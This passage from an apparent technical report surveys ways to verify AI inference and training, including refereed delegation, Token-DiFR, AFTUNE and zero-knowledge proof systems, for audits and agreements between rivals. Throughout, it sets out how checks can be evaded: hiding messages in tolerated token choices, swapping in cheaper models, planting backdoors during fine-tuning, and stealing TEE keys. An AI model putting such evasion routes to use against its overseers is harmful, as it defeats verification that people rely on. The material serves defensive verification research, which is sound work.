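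Withholding the answer also makes the check slower. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but it can process all the tokens of a finished text at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this often gives three to five times the throughput. A checker can use this speed only if the fast machine gets the whole claimed answer. As a compromise, the small device could reveal each claimed token after the fast machine has predicted it. The machine would still have to compute every token without having seen it, and one small difference would not invalidate the rest of the comparison, but the check would lose the speed advantage.

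### Two machines and a weak referee

When two machines have to agree, a mismatch stops the chain without showing which machine is wrong. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) describes a way to find out. A client gives the same job to two or more machines and gets the correct result as long as at least one of them is honest. A referee settles disagreements and can be a computer far too weak to do the whole job.

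Suppose the job starts with the number 3 and has eight steps, each of which doubles the number and subtracts 1. Machine X reports 513 and machine Y reports 517. The referee asks both machines for their intermediate results instead of repeating all eight steps.

| Referee's question | X | Y | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result after step 4? | 33 | 33 | They diverged in steps 5 to 8 |
| Result after step 6? | 129 | 130 | They diverged in step 5 or 6 |
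| Result after step 5? | 65 | 65 | They diverged in step 6 |

The referee now computes step 6 itself. Doubling 65 and subtracting 1 gives 129, so Y is wrong. This procedure is a binary search, or bisection. Each question halves the number of possible steps, so a job with a million steps takes about 20 questions.

Y can't avoid detection by inventing intermediate results. Whatever Y replies, the search ends at a step where X and Y have the same starting point but different results. If X is honest, the shared starting point and X's result are both correct, so the referee's own calculation of that step will contradict Y's result.

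In a real job, an intermediate result is a program's whole memory, so the machines send hashes of it instead. *Refereed delegation of computation* reports that the protocol is practical with real cloud servers. Blockchain systems such as Arbitrum and Optimism have since adopted the idea, according to Arun and colleagues.

A referee also stops one machine from blocking the pair on its own. If an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of controlling each machine, it has a 9.75 per cent chance of being able to block a pair without a referee. With a referee that works correctly, and a rule that a machine loses the dispute if it doesn't reply, the attacker must control both machines to block the pair, and the chance falls to 0.25 per cent. But an attacker that controls the referee and one machine can win any dispute, so the referee has to be as simple and well protected as possible.

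### Finding one wrong operation in a training run

Arun and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Gensyn AI, adapted refereed delegation to AI models. Hashing the model after every training step would take too long. For Llama-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, one hash of the weights and the training program's other stored values took around 15 seconds on an ordinary processor. Their protocol, Verde, therefore has the machines save the training state only occasionally and search in two phases.

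Suppose two machines report different results for the same training run of 8,000 steps, and each saved its state every 400 steps. The referee compares hashes of the 20 saved states from each machine and finds the first interval whose results differ. Both machines rerun those 400 steps, saving their state every 20 steps. The referee picks the first interval that differs, and the machines rerun its 20 steps, hashing the state after each one. Each machine has then repeated 420 steps, or about 5 per cent of the run, and the referee has identified the disputed step. With 100 saved states per round instead of 20, the machines would repeat about 1 per cent of the run, but storage for Llama-8B would grow from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

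A training step consists of many operations, such as matrix multiplications, in an agreed order. In the second phase, both machines send a hash for every operation in the disputed step, and the referee looks for the first one that differs. If the machines report different operations at that point, the referee consults the agreed description of the model. If they report different inputs, the referee uses a Merkle proof or the record of the operation that produced the input to determine which is correct. The referee runs the operation itself only when both machines report the same operation and input but different outputs. Running it takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

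The referee acts only if the machines disagree, so the client accepts a false result if both machines return it, whether through dishonesty or a shared bug. Arun and colleagues therefore want machines that are unlikely to collude or have related faults, and cite being in the same data centre as an example of a shared risk. The method at least doubles the computation, because two machines do the whole job. Both must also hold the model's weights, and the referee may receive a small piece of the weights to repeat an operation.

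Refereed delegation also requires two honest machines to get exactly the same result, down to the last bit. Ordinary AI software does not meet this requirement.

### Why honest machines disagree

Computers store most numbers in an AI model in **floating-point** form, with a limited number of digits, and round after every operation. The order of the operations can therefore change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 0.4 to 100 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then rounds 100.8 to 101.

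An AI chip splits long sums among thousands of small processors. The split differs between chips and programs, and it also changes on the same chip with the **batch size**, the number of requests the chip processes together. In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, the company Thinking Machines considers changes in batch size the main reason AI services give varying answers. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a customer's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service.

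The size of the differences depends mostly on how many bits each number has. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured them for models that turn text into lists of numbers for search. Changing the batch size shifted the results by about 0.0000001 with 32-bit numbers, by about 0.0001 with 16-bit numbers, and by up to 0.03 in one program that converts values to 8 bits while it runs. Repeated runs with the same 32-bit or 16-bit set-up gave identical results.

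A language model scores every possible next token, and a tiny shift in those scores can change the whole answer. If "yes" scores 2.3101 and "no" scores 2.3100, a change in the fourth decimal place can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different word. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Qwen3-235B received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always had to choose the highest-scoring token.

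Answers also depend on the seed for the model's random choices. A rerun with another seed can produce a completely different but equally valid answer.

### Making the results identical

Arun and colleagues remove the differences by fixing the order of operations on every chip. Their software library, RepOps, still lets a chip compute different entries of a matrix at the same time, but adds up the terms of each entry in a set order. This slows the computation. Running a version of Llama with 1 billion parameters took 58 per cent longer on an Nvidia A100 and more than three times as long on the older T4. With Llama-8B on a larger A100, running the model took 98 per cent longer and fine-tuning 126 per cent longer. RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers and one GPU per machine, so it is not ready for the largest models, which run on many GPUs and usually use numbers with fewer bits.

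Using whole numbers avoids the problem, because their sum is the same in any order as long as it fits in the space available. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes a program that uses only whole numbers and gets bit-identical results on a CPU and a GPU. In one test, the image model SAM 2.1 outlined an object, and all 65,536 pixels in the outline matched those of a floating-point version. The paper compares the program's speed only with a slow version of the same program, so it doesn't show how the method would affect the speed of a commercial service. A developer would also have to run its model this way from the start.

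*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a method that leaves the developer's software unchanged and imitates its rounding afterwards. Common programs for running language models give the same output each time if the batch and other conditions are the same. Given these conditions, a checker can repeat the exact order of operations in software, even on a different model of Nvidia GPU. The method fails if the program uses atomic operations, in which parallel processors add to the same number in whatever order they finish.

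The main argument for exact matching is that any tolerance could help a cheat avoid detection. Cankaya names three things a cheat might hide this way: messages in the output, unreported changes to the software, and undeclared requests that the chip processes in the same batch as declared ones. Exact matching makes rounding errors evidence of what the hardware was doing. For example, an undeclared request changes the batch, which could alter the rounding in the results of the declared requests. However, the developer has to log more, including the batch size for every step, and one missing detail can make an honest record look false.

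### Telling rounding from cheating

Karvonen and colleagues accept that the outputs may differ and ask whether the difference is larger than rounding can explain. Their test, Token-DiFR, requires the weights and the seed. The Verifier's machine reads the prompt and the claimed answer, and computes its own scores for every token. It adds the random numbers from the seed, scaled by the temperature T, a setting that controls how random the choice is. The token with the highest total is the one the Verifier's machine would have chosen. The test then measures how far the claimed token falls short:

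difference = (score + T × random number) for the Verifier's token − the same sum for the claimed token.

Suppose "safe" has a total of 7.42 and "secure" has 7.41. If the developer's cluster output "secure", the difference is 0.01, which rounding can easily cause. If it output "harmless", with a total of 4.10, the difference is 3.32, which rounding is very unlikely to cause. The test averages these differences over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold from honest runs.

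Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three open models, using about a million tokens for each of nine set-ups per model. With the same seed, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. After 300 tokens, about a page of text, the test could almost perfectly distinguish the declared model from a version with its weights compressed to 4 bits. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect milder compression, in which the model's working memory was stored in 8 bits.

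Using the seed makes the test much harder to fool. A simpler test measures only how likely the claimed text is under the declared model. A provider can run a cheaper model and adjust its temperature until the average likelihood is right. In the experiment, this made the simpler test barely better than guessing, but Token-DiFR still detected the cheaper model. If the Verifier can't control the seed, it can request answers at temperature zero, which removes the randomness from token selection. But a dishonest provider could run the proper model only for those requests.

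The test worked less well when honest machines differed more. Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest runs on A100 and H200 GPUs to set the threshold for one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. With that threshold, the standard version of the test could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, though it could when the Verifier used the same kind of machine as the provider. Another popular program for running the same model differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit saving did. They left that program out of the honest group and note that users have to decide which differences are acceptable.

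A test over 5,000 to 10,000 tokens gives one result for the whole batch, so a developer could put one altered answer among many honest ones. This matters to a Verifier that worries about single events. If the Verifier examined each answer separately, a completely invented answer would probably still stand out, but a few changed words might not. The test's tolerance also leaves room for hidden messages. If a developer could choose freely between two tokens at 2 per cent of positions, it could hide about 20 million bits, or 2.5 megabytes, in a billion tokens, which is very little compared with a one-terabyte model but enough for a great deal of text.

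A variant called Activation-DiFR compares numbers from inside the model. The provider compresses them into a short fingerprint for each token, and the Verifier's machine recomputes it. This detected the 4-bit model after two tokens. But it shows only that the model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A provider could invent an answer, run the declared model over it and submit a matching fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend using both tests when the stakes are high.

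### Comparing only the meaning

Sometimes the checker has neither the weights nor the seed, for instance when a stage uses another company's model over the internet. It can then only ask the model again and judge whether the new answer means roughly the same as the recorded one. Alimoğlu tested this method on a Claude model with general-knowledge questions from HotpotQA, a public dataset.

He used a small language model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, then measured the distance between the lists. A distance of 0 means the lists point in the same direction, and larger values mean the texts are less similar. The model answered thirty questions three times each. He used half of the questions to find the most accurate threshold, 0.608, and the other half to test it. The check accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers to the same question and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to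 different questions.

That test used a crude forgery, an answer to a different question. Alimoğlu then asked the model to answer the right question confidently but wrongly. The checker reran each question five times and compared the median distance with the threshold. It accepted 27 of 29 invented answers. One of them reversed the order and dates of two American Civil War battles, and its distance from a correct answer was only 0.115. The distance measures whether two texts are about the same thing, so a false account of a battle can be close to a true one.

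More reruns did not help. With one rerun, 26 of 29 invented answers passed. Extra reruns make the estimate of the distance more accurate, but if the true distance is below the threshold, a more accurate estimate will be below it too.

The fixed threshold has to suit the questions with the most varied answers, which makes it far too generous for the others. Honest reruns typically differed from the record by only 0.088. Alimoğlu therefore tried a threshold for each execution, based on how much the five reruns differ from one another:

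threshold = average distance between reruns + one standard deviation.

If the reruns are 0.09 apart on average with a standard deviation of 0.03, the threshold is 0.12. An invented answer with a distance of 0.24 would fail, but it would pass with a threshold of 0.608. This rule caught 19 of the 29 invented answers without rejecting an honest one. The best constant threshold that also rejected no honest answer was 0.437, and it caught 9. Alimoğlu could find that constant only because he had the results of the attacks, which a real Verifier would not have.

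| What the recorder submitted | Rejected at 0.608 | Rejected at 0.437 | Rejected by threshold per execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Answer to another question | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Invented answer to the same question | 2 of 29 | 9 of 29 | 19 of 29 |
| Invented answer aimed at the fixed threshold | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Invented answer aimed at the threshold per execution | 0 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

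The last attacker knew the rule and estimated the threshold with five reruns of its own. The check caught it in 11 of 15 cases. In 8 of those, the answer was too far from the reruns to pass even by the attacker's own estimate, so knowing the exact threshold would not have helped. The other 3 depended on the attacker not knowing the threshold, which comes from reruns done after it has committed. But a real attacker could also decide not to cheat when its chances look bad. Leaving out five such cases reduced the detection rate to 6 of 10.

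If 0.1 per cent of records are false, 3,200 checks have only a 20 per cent chance of finding any when the method catches 2 of 29 false records. The chance rises to 88 per cent when it catches 19 of 29. But each check then takes five reruns, and with only three, the rule wrongly rejected 3 of 15 honest answers. It rejected none with five, although 15 honest trials are too few to rule out a false rejection rate of up to 20 per cent.

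The experiment had other limits. Alimoğlu worked alone, used one main model, and ran the pipeline as a single process instead of on separate machines. He also did not build the new threshold into the commitments. The numbers would probably change with another model or distance measure, but the basic weakness is likely to remain, because a cheater can tailor output to any public measure of similarity. If the Verifier's machine can have the weights and the seed, a test like Token-DiFR is much stronger.

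### Sampling a fine-tuning run

A company that wants to adapt a proprietary model to its own data has to let the model's owner do the training. The company can't see the weights, so it can't tell whether the owner skipped half the training or planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase sets off. AFTUNE, a system by Jin, Zhang and colleagues, lets the company check parts of the run afterwards.

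AFTUNE divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps. The provider trains on its normal hardware, stores the numbers that enter and leave each block, and sends the customer hashes of those numbers. The customer later picks blocks, and a TEE on the provider's premises recomputes them and reports whether the results agree. The output of one block is the input of the next, so neighbouring blocks must have matching hashes where they meet. The TEE only needs to hold one block at a time, so this works for models too large to fit inside it.

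For Qwen3-14B, the records made training 11 to 28 per cent slower and took up 179 to 304 gigabytes for 2,048 training examples. Checking is slow because the TEE runs on an ordinary processor. For Llama-3.1-8B, with blocks of four layers and eight steps, the whole training run took 76 seconds and checking a single block took 48. Several TEEs can check blocks in parallel, but checking everything would take far more computing time than the training itself.

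The chance of detection depends on how many blocks the provider has to falsify. Jin, Zhang and colleagues calculated it for this set-up.

| What the provider did | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped half of the training steps | 5% of all blocks | 99.3% |
| Skipped a quarter of the steps | 5% of all blocks | 87.3% |
| Replaced 10% of the training examples | 20% of all blocks | 35.9% |
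| Replaced 10% of the training examples | 10% of the blocks that receive the data | 97.8% |
| Altered 10% of the weights at one step | 50% of all blocks | 50.0% |

Skipping steps leaves traces in many blocks, so checking a small sample is enough to detect it. False training data enter the model only through certain blocks, and a customer that concentrates on these has a much better chance of finding the data with fewer checks. Altering some of the weights once may affect only one block, and the chance of finding the change is then the share of blocks the customer checks. Such a change may be enough to insert a backdoor, so a customer that wants to rule this out has to check every block.

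The TEE and the provider's GPUs round differently, so AFTUNE also needs a tolerance. Jin, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a provider could hide malicious changes within that tolerance. Weight changes large enough to plant a backdoor were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences. Checks of the model's later answers were less secure. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, rounding differences were about as large as some changes that could alter an answer. With 32-bit numbers, rounding differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and clearly smaller than those changes. Jin, Zhang and colleagues therefore consider 32 bits the minimum for checking answers, although many services use fewer bits to save time and memory.

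AFTUNE assumes that nobody has broken the TEE, which runs on a server in the provider's data centre. The provider could use an interposer to steal the TEE's signing key, as in the TEE.fail attack, and then report that every block passed. The customer could avoid this by recomputing blocks on its own machines, but the provider would then have to share the weights in those blocks, which it wants to keep secret.

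## Passing on a mathematical proof instead of trust in a machine

Attestation requires the receiver to trust a chip's secret key, and re-execution requires it to trust the machine that does the rerun, which also needs the model's weights. A stage can avoid both kinds of trust by attaching a mathematical proof that its output follows from its input. The receiver checks the proof on its own computer, and the result holds even if an attacker controls all of the sender's hardware. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system for language models and notes that anyone can check the proof at any later time, without the weights.

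In the example, machine B could then belong to the developer. It would run the model M, send the answers to C with a proof that M produced them, and keep the weights in the developer's own building. The drawback is that the proofs take a lot of computing. Solberg's system takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it, and some other systems take hundreds or thousands of times as long.

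### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, set out the properties that such a proof system should have.

- **Completeness** means that an honest sender with a true claim can convince the receiver. (This is a different use of the word from completeness of a record, where no work is missing.)
- **Soundness** means that a cheating sender has only a tiny chance of getting a false claim accepted.
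- **Zero knowledge** means that the receiver learns nothing except that the claim is true. Formally, a program that knows only the claim could produce messages that look just like the real ones, so the real ones can't give away the secret.

A system can have the first two properties without the third. Solberg calculates that a false proof has about a 1 in 10³¹ chance of passing Sable's checks, but Sable is not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the numbers inside the model, and he estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak secret weights. If every answer needed its own proof, two runs of a 10,000-question test would reach that number.

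### Turning a forward pass into equations

A forward pass is one run of a model over a text. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, in which every output is a sum of products. B can write each sum as an equation between whole numbers. It then commits to the weights and all intermediate results and must prove to C that the equations hold.

C could check every equation, but that would be as much work as running M. The **sumcheck protocol** lets C check a huge sum by looking at very few numbers. Suppose B claims that 2, 5, 6 and 7 add up to 20. These are the values of

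g(x, y) = 2 + 3x + 4y − 2xy

when x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. B adds up the terms for y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, the line 8 + 4x. C takes its values at x = 0 and x = 1 and checks that 8 + 12 = 20.
2. C picks a random x, say 5. The line gives 28 there, so B now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 28.
3. B sends g(5, y), which is 17 − 6y. C checks that 17 + 11 = 28.
4. C picks a random y, say 3, where this line gives −1. B opens its commitment at that one point, and C sees that g(5, 3) is indeed −1.

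If B claimed a total of 21, it would have to send a false line, such as 8 + 5x. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the false line almost certainly gives a wrong value at C's random x. Here it gives 33 instead of 28. B then has to defend the wrong value in the next round, and C detects the false claim when B opens the commitment. In a real matrix product, B sends simple curves instead of lines, and C picks from a very large range of numbers. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds.

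Some functions in a model are not sums of products. For these, B and C agree on a table of all valid input-output pairs, and B proves that every pair it used is in the table (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*). A table for 16-bit inputs has 65,536 rows.

B and C do not have to be online together. Instead of waiting for C's random choice, B can use a hash of everything it has sent so far, because it can't control what the hash will be. The proof then becomes a file that B can pass on like any other handoff record.

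Proof systems calculate modulo a prime number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by it. Modulo 101, for example, 250 and 48 are the same number, so B could cheat by replacing one with the other and still satisfy the equation. Sable uses a prime of about 2.1 billion, and Solberg had to prove for every type of equation that the true values stay below it.

### Tying the proof to M and to A's log

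The weights and all intermediate results can stay hidden. C needs the model's architecture (in most systems), the seed for the model's random choices, and the commitments to the weights, questions and answers. For training, the procedure is usually public too, although *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that it is often a trade secret.

A zero-knowledge proof hides secrets from those who receive it, but not from the machine that creates it. If the developer owns B, the developer can read the test questions, because B needs them in plain text to run M. A Verifier that wants to keep its questions secret therefore still needs a protected machine for this stage.

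C also has to compare the commitments in the proof with the declared model and with the questions and answers in A's log, because the developer could run a more cautious model than the declared one and truthfully prove that this model wrote the answers. Like any handoff record, the proof should also contain the run identifier and the nonce.

This comparison is hard because A hashes its log with SHA-256, which takes many equations to express. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) estimates about 7,500 equations for one step of SHA-256, compared with 75 for Poseidon, a hash function designed for proofs. A could avoid most of this work by hashing the log with both functions and signing both results.

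The model in the proof may also differ slightly from M. AI chips usually work with rounded floating-point numbers, while most proof systems need whole numbers. Solberg converted the model Qwen2.5-32B to whole numbers and found that its most likely next token matched the original's at only 86.3 per cent of positions. After a few words, the two versions would often give different answers. The developer therefore can't serve the original to customers and prove the answers with the converted version. It has to serve the converted version, which must also pass the safety test. The loss of quality may be small, since converted versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

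### One proof for the whole chain

Checking a proof is a computation, so a machine can prove that it has checked another machine's proof. Chiesa and colleagues trace this idea to Valiant (2008) and to Chiesa and Tromer (2010). Valiant's **incrementally verifiable computation** covers a long computation done step by step. Chiesa and Tromer's **proof-carrying data** covers machines that distrust one another and pass on results, which may come from several sources at once.

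Let zᵢ be the output of step i and πᵢ the proof that goes with it. Then πᵢ proves that the machine knows an earlier output zᵢ₋₁, a proof πᵢ₋₁ and private data wᵢ such that

zᵢ = Fᵢ(zᵢ₋₁, wᵢ), and πᵢ₋₁ is a valid proof for zᵢ₋₁.

Fᵢ is the program for step i. If the last proof is valid, the one before it must have been valid too, and so on back to the start. With the four machines, the chain would work as follows.

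1. A records the questions and answers and signs their hashes. It has nothing to prove, because no equation can show what passed through a cable.
2. B proves that it knows weights that match the commitment to M, that M gives the recorded answers to the recorded questions, and that A's signature is valid.
3. C proves that B's proof is valid and that the agreed grading program gives those answers a certain score.
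4. D proves that C's proof is valid and that the score is above or below the pass mark.

The Verifier checks only D's proof. It compares its own copies of the public values with those in the proof, such as A's key, the nonce, the commitment to M and the pass mark. The proof reveals whether M passed but not the score or the answers.

An attacker who controls B, C and D can no longer produce a false "pass". In the earlier calculation, an unchecked chain of these three machines had a 14.3 per cent risk of a false verdict. With proofs, the only remaining risks are a flaw in the proof system and any risk at A. The attacker can still stop the chain or steal any secrets the machines hold.

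For four stages, the Verifier could also check three separate proofs and make sure the hashes match where the stages meet. Combining proofs is more useful when there are thousands of them. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 mebibytes, so proofs for 10,000 answers of that length would fill about 1.4 terabytes. One processor core would need about 53 hours to check them.

Sable can't combine its proofs yet. Solberg has built one component, which proves hash calculations at 2.8 microseconds each. Checking one 4,096-token proof takes 4.2 million hash calculations, so proving those alone would add about 12 seconds per proof.

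Combined proofs also have a weaker theoretical basis. Security analyses often treat a hash function as a black box that gives random outputs. A proof about another proof has to describe the function's actual computation, so the usual analysis no longer applies directly.

### When a person does the grading

C can prove its score only if the grading is a computation. In the August 2026 pilot with Gemini, AVERI's staff graded the answers, and no set of equations describes their judgement.

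Chiesa and colleagues show that some computations that rely on an outside source have no zero-knowledge proof, even if the receiver may take much longer than the computation itself. One of their examples is a company that claims to have a secret molecule that passes every laboratory test. A cheat could pick a random molecule and invent its test results. The receiver can detect this only by asking the laboratory about that molecule, which requires knowing the molecule. Their theorem treats the source's answers as random, so some practical cases may be easier.

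Signatures can avoid this problem. If AVERI's graders signed every answer together with its grade, C could prove that it holds a valid signature for each grade and that the grades add up to the score. The Verifier would see neither the answers nor the individual grades, but it would have to trust the graders to be honest and to keep their signing key secure.

### What it costs to prove an answer

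zkLLM, a system that Sun, Li and Zhang published in 2024, took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass of LLaMA-2-13B over 2,048 tokens. Newer systems are much faster.

| System | Model | What one proof covers | Time per token | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMA-2-13B | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 0.39 s | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | A whole reply, here 4,096 tokens with the prompt | 0.023 s | No |
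| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | By default, the token that follows a text of 1,024 tokens | 0.009 s | Yes |

The times are for different GPUs and tasks, so they are only roughly comparable. The figures for FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, come from Solberg's description. Llama 4 Maverick has 401 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for each token, so proving it takes less computation than its size suggests. Xia and colleagues also list a claim by the company Attestable that it can prove 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B, but the source is a company blog post without peer review.

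Independent tests can give slower times than the published ones. Xia and colleagues ran a modified version of zkLLM's public code on a model with 7 billion parameters. At the speed they measured for one layer, the whole model would take about 25 minutes, nearly twice the published time for a model with 13 billion. Their set-up differed in several ways, so the result does not directly refute the published time. Other published figures are projections. *NanoZK* (2026) projects that twelve machines working in parallel would take about two minutes for GPT-2, based on much smaller runs on ordinary processors.

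The time and cost are already acceptable for a single test. Solberg puts a 4,096-token proof at 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents. If each of the 10,000 questions in the example needed a proof that long, the proofs would cost about $640 and take 100 GPUs less than three hours.

A busy data centre could prove only a random sample of its requests. Suppose 200,000 GPUs answer 17 billion requests a day and another 100 GPUs create proofs at zkLLM's speed. Each of those 100 can make about 108 proofs a day, or roughly 10,800 in total. By the sampling formula, if more than 0.028 per cent of the day's requests broke the rules, the sample would have at least a 95 per cent chance of including one of them. The extra GPUs are only 0.05 per cent of the fleet.

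But 0.028 per cent of 17 billion is nearly 5 million requests a day. At Sable's speed, the same 100 GPUs could make about 93,000 proofs and lower the limit to 0.0032 per cent, which is still about 550,000 requests. The calculation also assumes that each request needs only one proof and that the model is no larger than the one measured. Still, proofs make each check more reliable than a rerun with a tolerance, and the weights don't have to be sent to another machine.

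### Proving how a model was trained

A proof of training has to cover far more than a forward pass. Each training step also works backwards through the model to compute how to change the weights, and a large run has many thousands of steps. *zkDL* (2023), which describes itself as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training, combines the proofs for different layers and steps. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small image model.

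Fine-tuning is easier to prove if only a small add-on to the model changes. Xia and colleagues tested VeriLoRA, a system of this kind, on a 7-billion-parameter model. Proving one step with 2,048 tokens took 253 seconds, or 11,100 times as long as the step itself. Proving a run of 10,000 steps would take one GPU 29 days.

*zkLLMPoT* avoids this overhead by proving the outcome of training instead of the process. The developer commits to the finished model, an auditor chooses some inputs, and the developer proves that the model reaches the claimed performance on them. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, the main operations took 131 seconds, and this time doesn't depend on how long the model was trained. But such a proof can't show which data the developer used, so it couldn't verify compliance with a rule against training on certain biological sequences.

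In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to check pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B. The developer commits to its data, starting weights and training procedure. During training it publishes hashes of six intermediate results per layer at every step, while network taps hash the traffic between servers. An auditor then picks steps at random. The developer reruns them on its own GPUs and proves that a random sample of the resulting numbers is correct and matches the hashes. The output hash of each layer has to equal the input hash of the next, which links the separate proofs. The equations in the proofs would describe the GPU's own rounding, so the developer would not have to convert the model to whole numbers.

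Most of their figures are projections.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from making training exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion parameters and eight GPUs |
| Slowdown from hashing during training | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for software that they have yet to optimise |
| Proof of one full training step | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs | Calculated from an assumed proving speed |
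| Working proof of concept | Within 36 months | Forecast |

Baker and colleagues estimated that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. The new proposal's target is an extra cost of 2 to 10 per cent. Much of the difference comes from sampling, which by its designers' calculation cuts the number of equations per step by a factor of about 82,000. The developer would also prove only some of the steps. These savings weaken the guarantee. The suggested number of challenges for a run of 100,000 steps is about 10,600, most of them small. Any particular step would have about a 10 per cent chance of being challenged, so tampering with a single step would probably go undetected.

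The proposal also has a large gap in its evidence, because nobody has yet produced a proof of the backward pass of training for a complete language model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this their highest-risk milestone and would start with a model of a million parameters, 405,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. Their design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their parameters for each token, such as Llama 4 Maverick. The 36-month timeline therefore looks optimistic to me for checking the most advanced models, as opposed to producing a demonstration.

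### Chips built for proving

Special hardware could make proofs faster to produce, but the published speed-ups are easy to misread. Xia and colleagues reviewed twenty designs and found reported tests on an AI model, or a circuit based on one, for only three. All three used image models much smaller than today's language models, and one set of results came from a simulated chip.

Many designs also speed up only one part of the work. Chimera, which uses GPUs, made the sumcheck part about eight times as fast, but the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast, because other parts then took up most of the time. In general, if a chip speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of k, the whole job becomes

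1 / (1 − s + s/k)

times as fast. With s at 30 per cent, even an infinitely fast chip gives a factor of only 1.4. Xia and colleagues found that the slowest part varies between proof systems and with the length of the text, so a chip built for one system may do little for another.

Memory can be a stricter limit than speed. One fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model did not fit on a 40-gigabyte GPU but ran on an 80-gigabyte one.

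### False claims that pass the check

The software can be wrong even when the mathematics is sound. The modified zkLLM code that Xia and colleagues tested did not tie the values of the weights to the claim, so a proof remained valid after somebody changed them. A developer could have exploited this to run another model. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a proof assistant that checks mathematical arguments by computer, to confirm that their protocol is secure, but they have only tested the programs that implement it. For important verdicts, the Verifier could require proofs from two separately written systems, which would roughly double the cost.

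Some proof systems also need a secret random number for setup, and anyone who keeps a copy can forge proofs. If several parties generate the number together, the setup is safe as long as at least one of them deletes its share. Sable relies on hashes and has no such secret.

A proof can be valid even when the data behind it is false. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that fetches a weather report. Cryptography can show that the report came from a certain website, but not that it is raining. Similarly, if an intruder makes A log questions that nobody asked, B can run M on them and produce a valid proof.

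The model can be misleading too. Xia and colleagues cite an attack in which a provider chooses weights that make a large model do no more than a much smaller one could. The architecture and the number of parameters look right, and the proof is valid because the provider ran the model it committed to. A customer who pays for a large model would be cheated, and a regulator who estimates computing power from the declared size would get the wrong figure.

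Like attestation, a proof can't show that C's grading program catches dangerous answers, and it can't reveal test runs or requests that nobody recorded.

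## Verification between rivals who share no trusted chip

Two hostile states may have no chip or computer that both trust. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya of MIRI, proposes a design for this case. Cankaya published the draft to invite criticism and included questions to experts throughout. He would switch to zero-knowledge proofs if they required little enough computation.

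The draft assumes that each party is a government that acts together with all its companies and has some of the best hackers in the world. It also assumes that the Prover wants to break the agreement without getting caught (a covert adversary) and that the Verifier wants to steal weights, code and training data. Cankaya considers running an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to catch. He argues that a system that can detect this can also detect unapproved models and secret training.

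### Why the rivals do not build a chip together

The two states could design a chip in the open, inspect it together and use it for verification, but inspection may miss a deliberate flaw. Researchers have built a hardware trojan, a weakness hidden in a chip, by changing only the dopants (the impurities that control how silicon conducts). This adds no parts and leaves the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would probably not reveal it. A 2026 survey of chip manufacturing by Ilhan, Withers and others, cited by Cankaya and colleagues, concludes that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. An attacker can also hide a flaw in a part of the design bought from a supplier or swap one piece of silicon inside the package, and no update can repair such flaws after installation.

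Simple chips often depend on complicated ones. A device that reads an optical cable, for example, needs a sophisticated signal processor to turn changes in brightness into bits.

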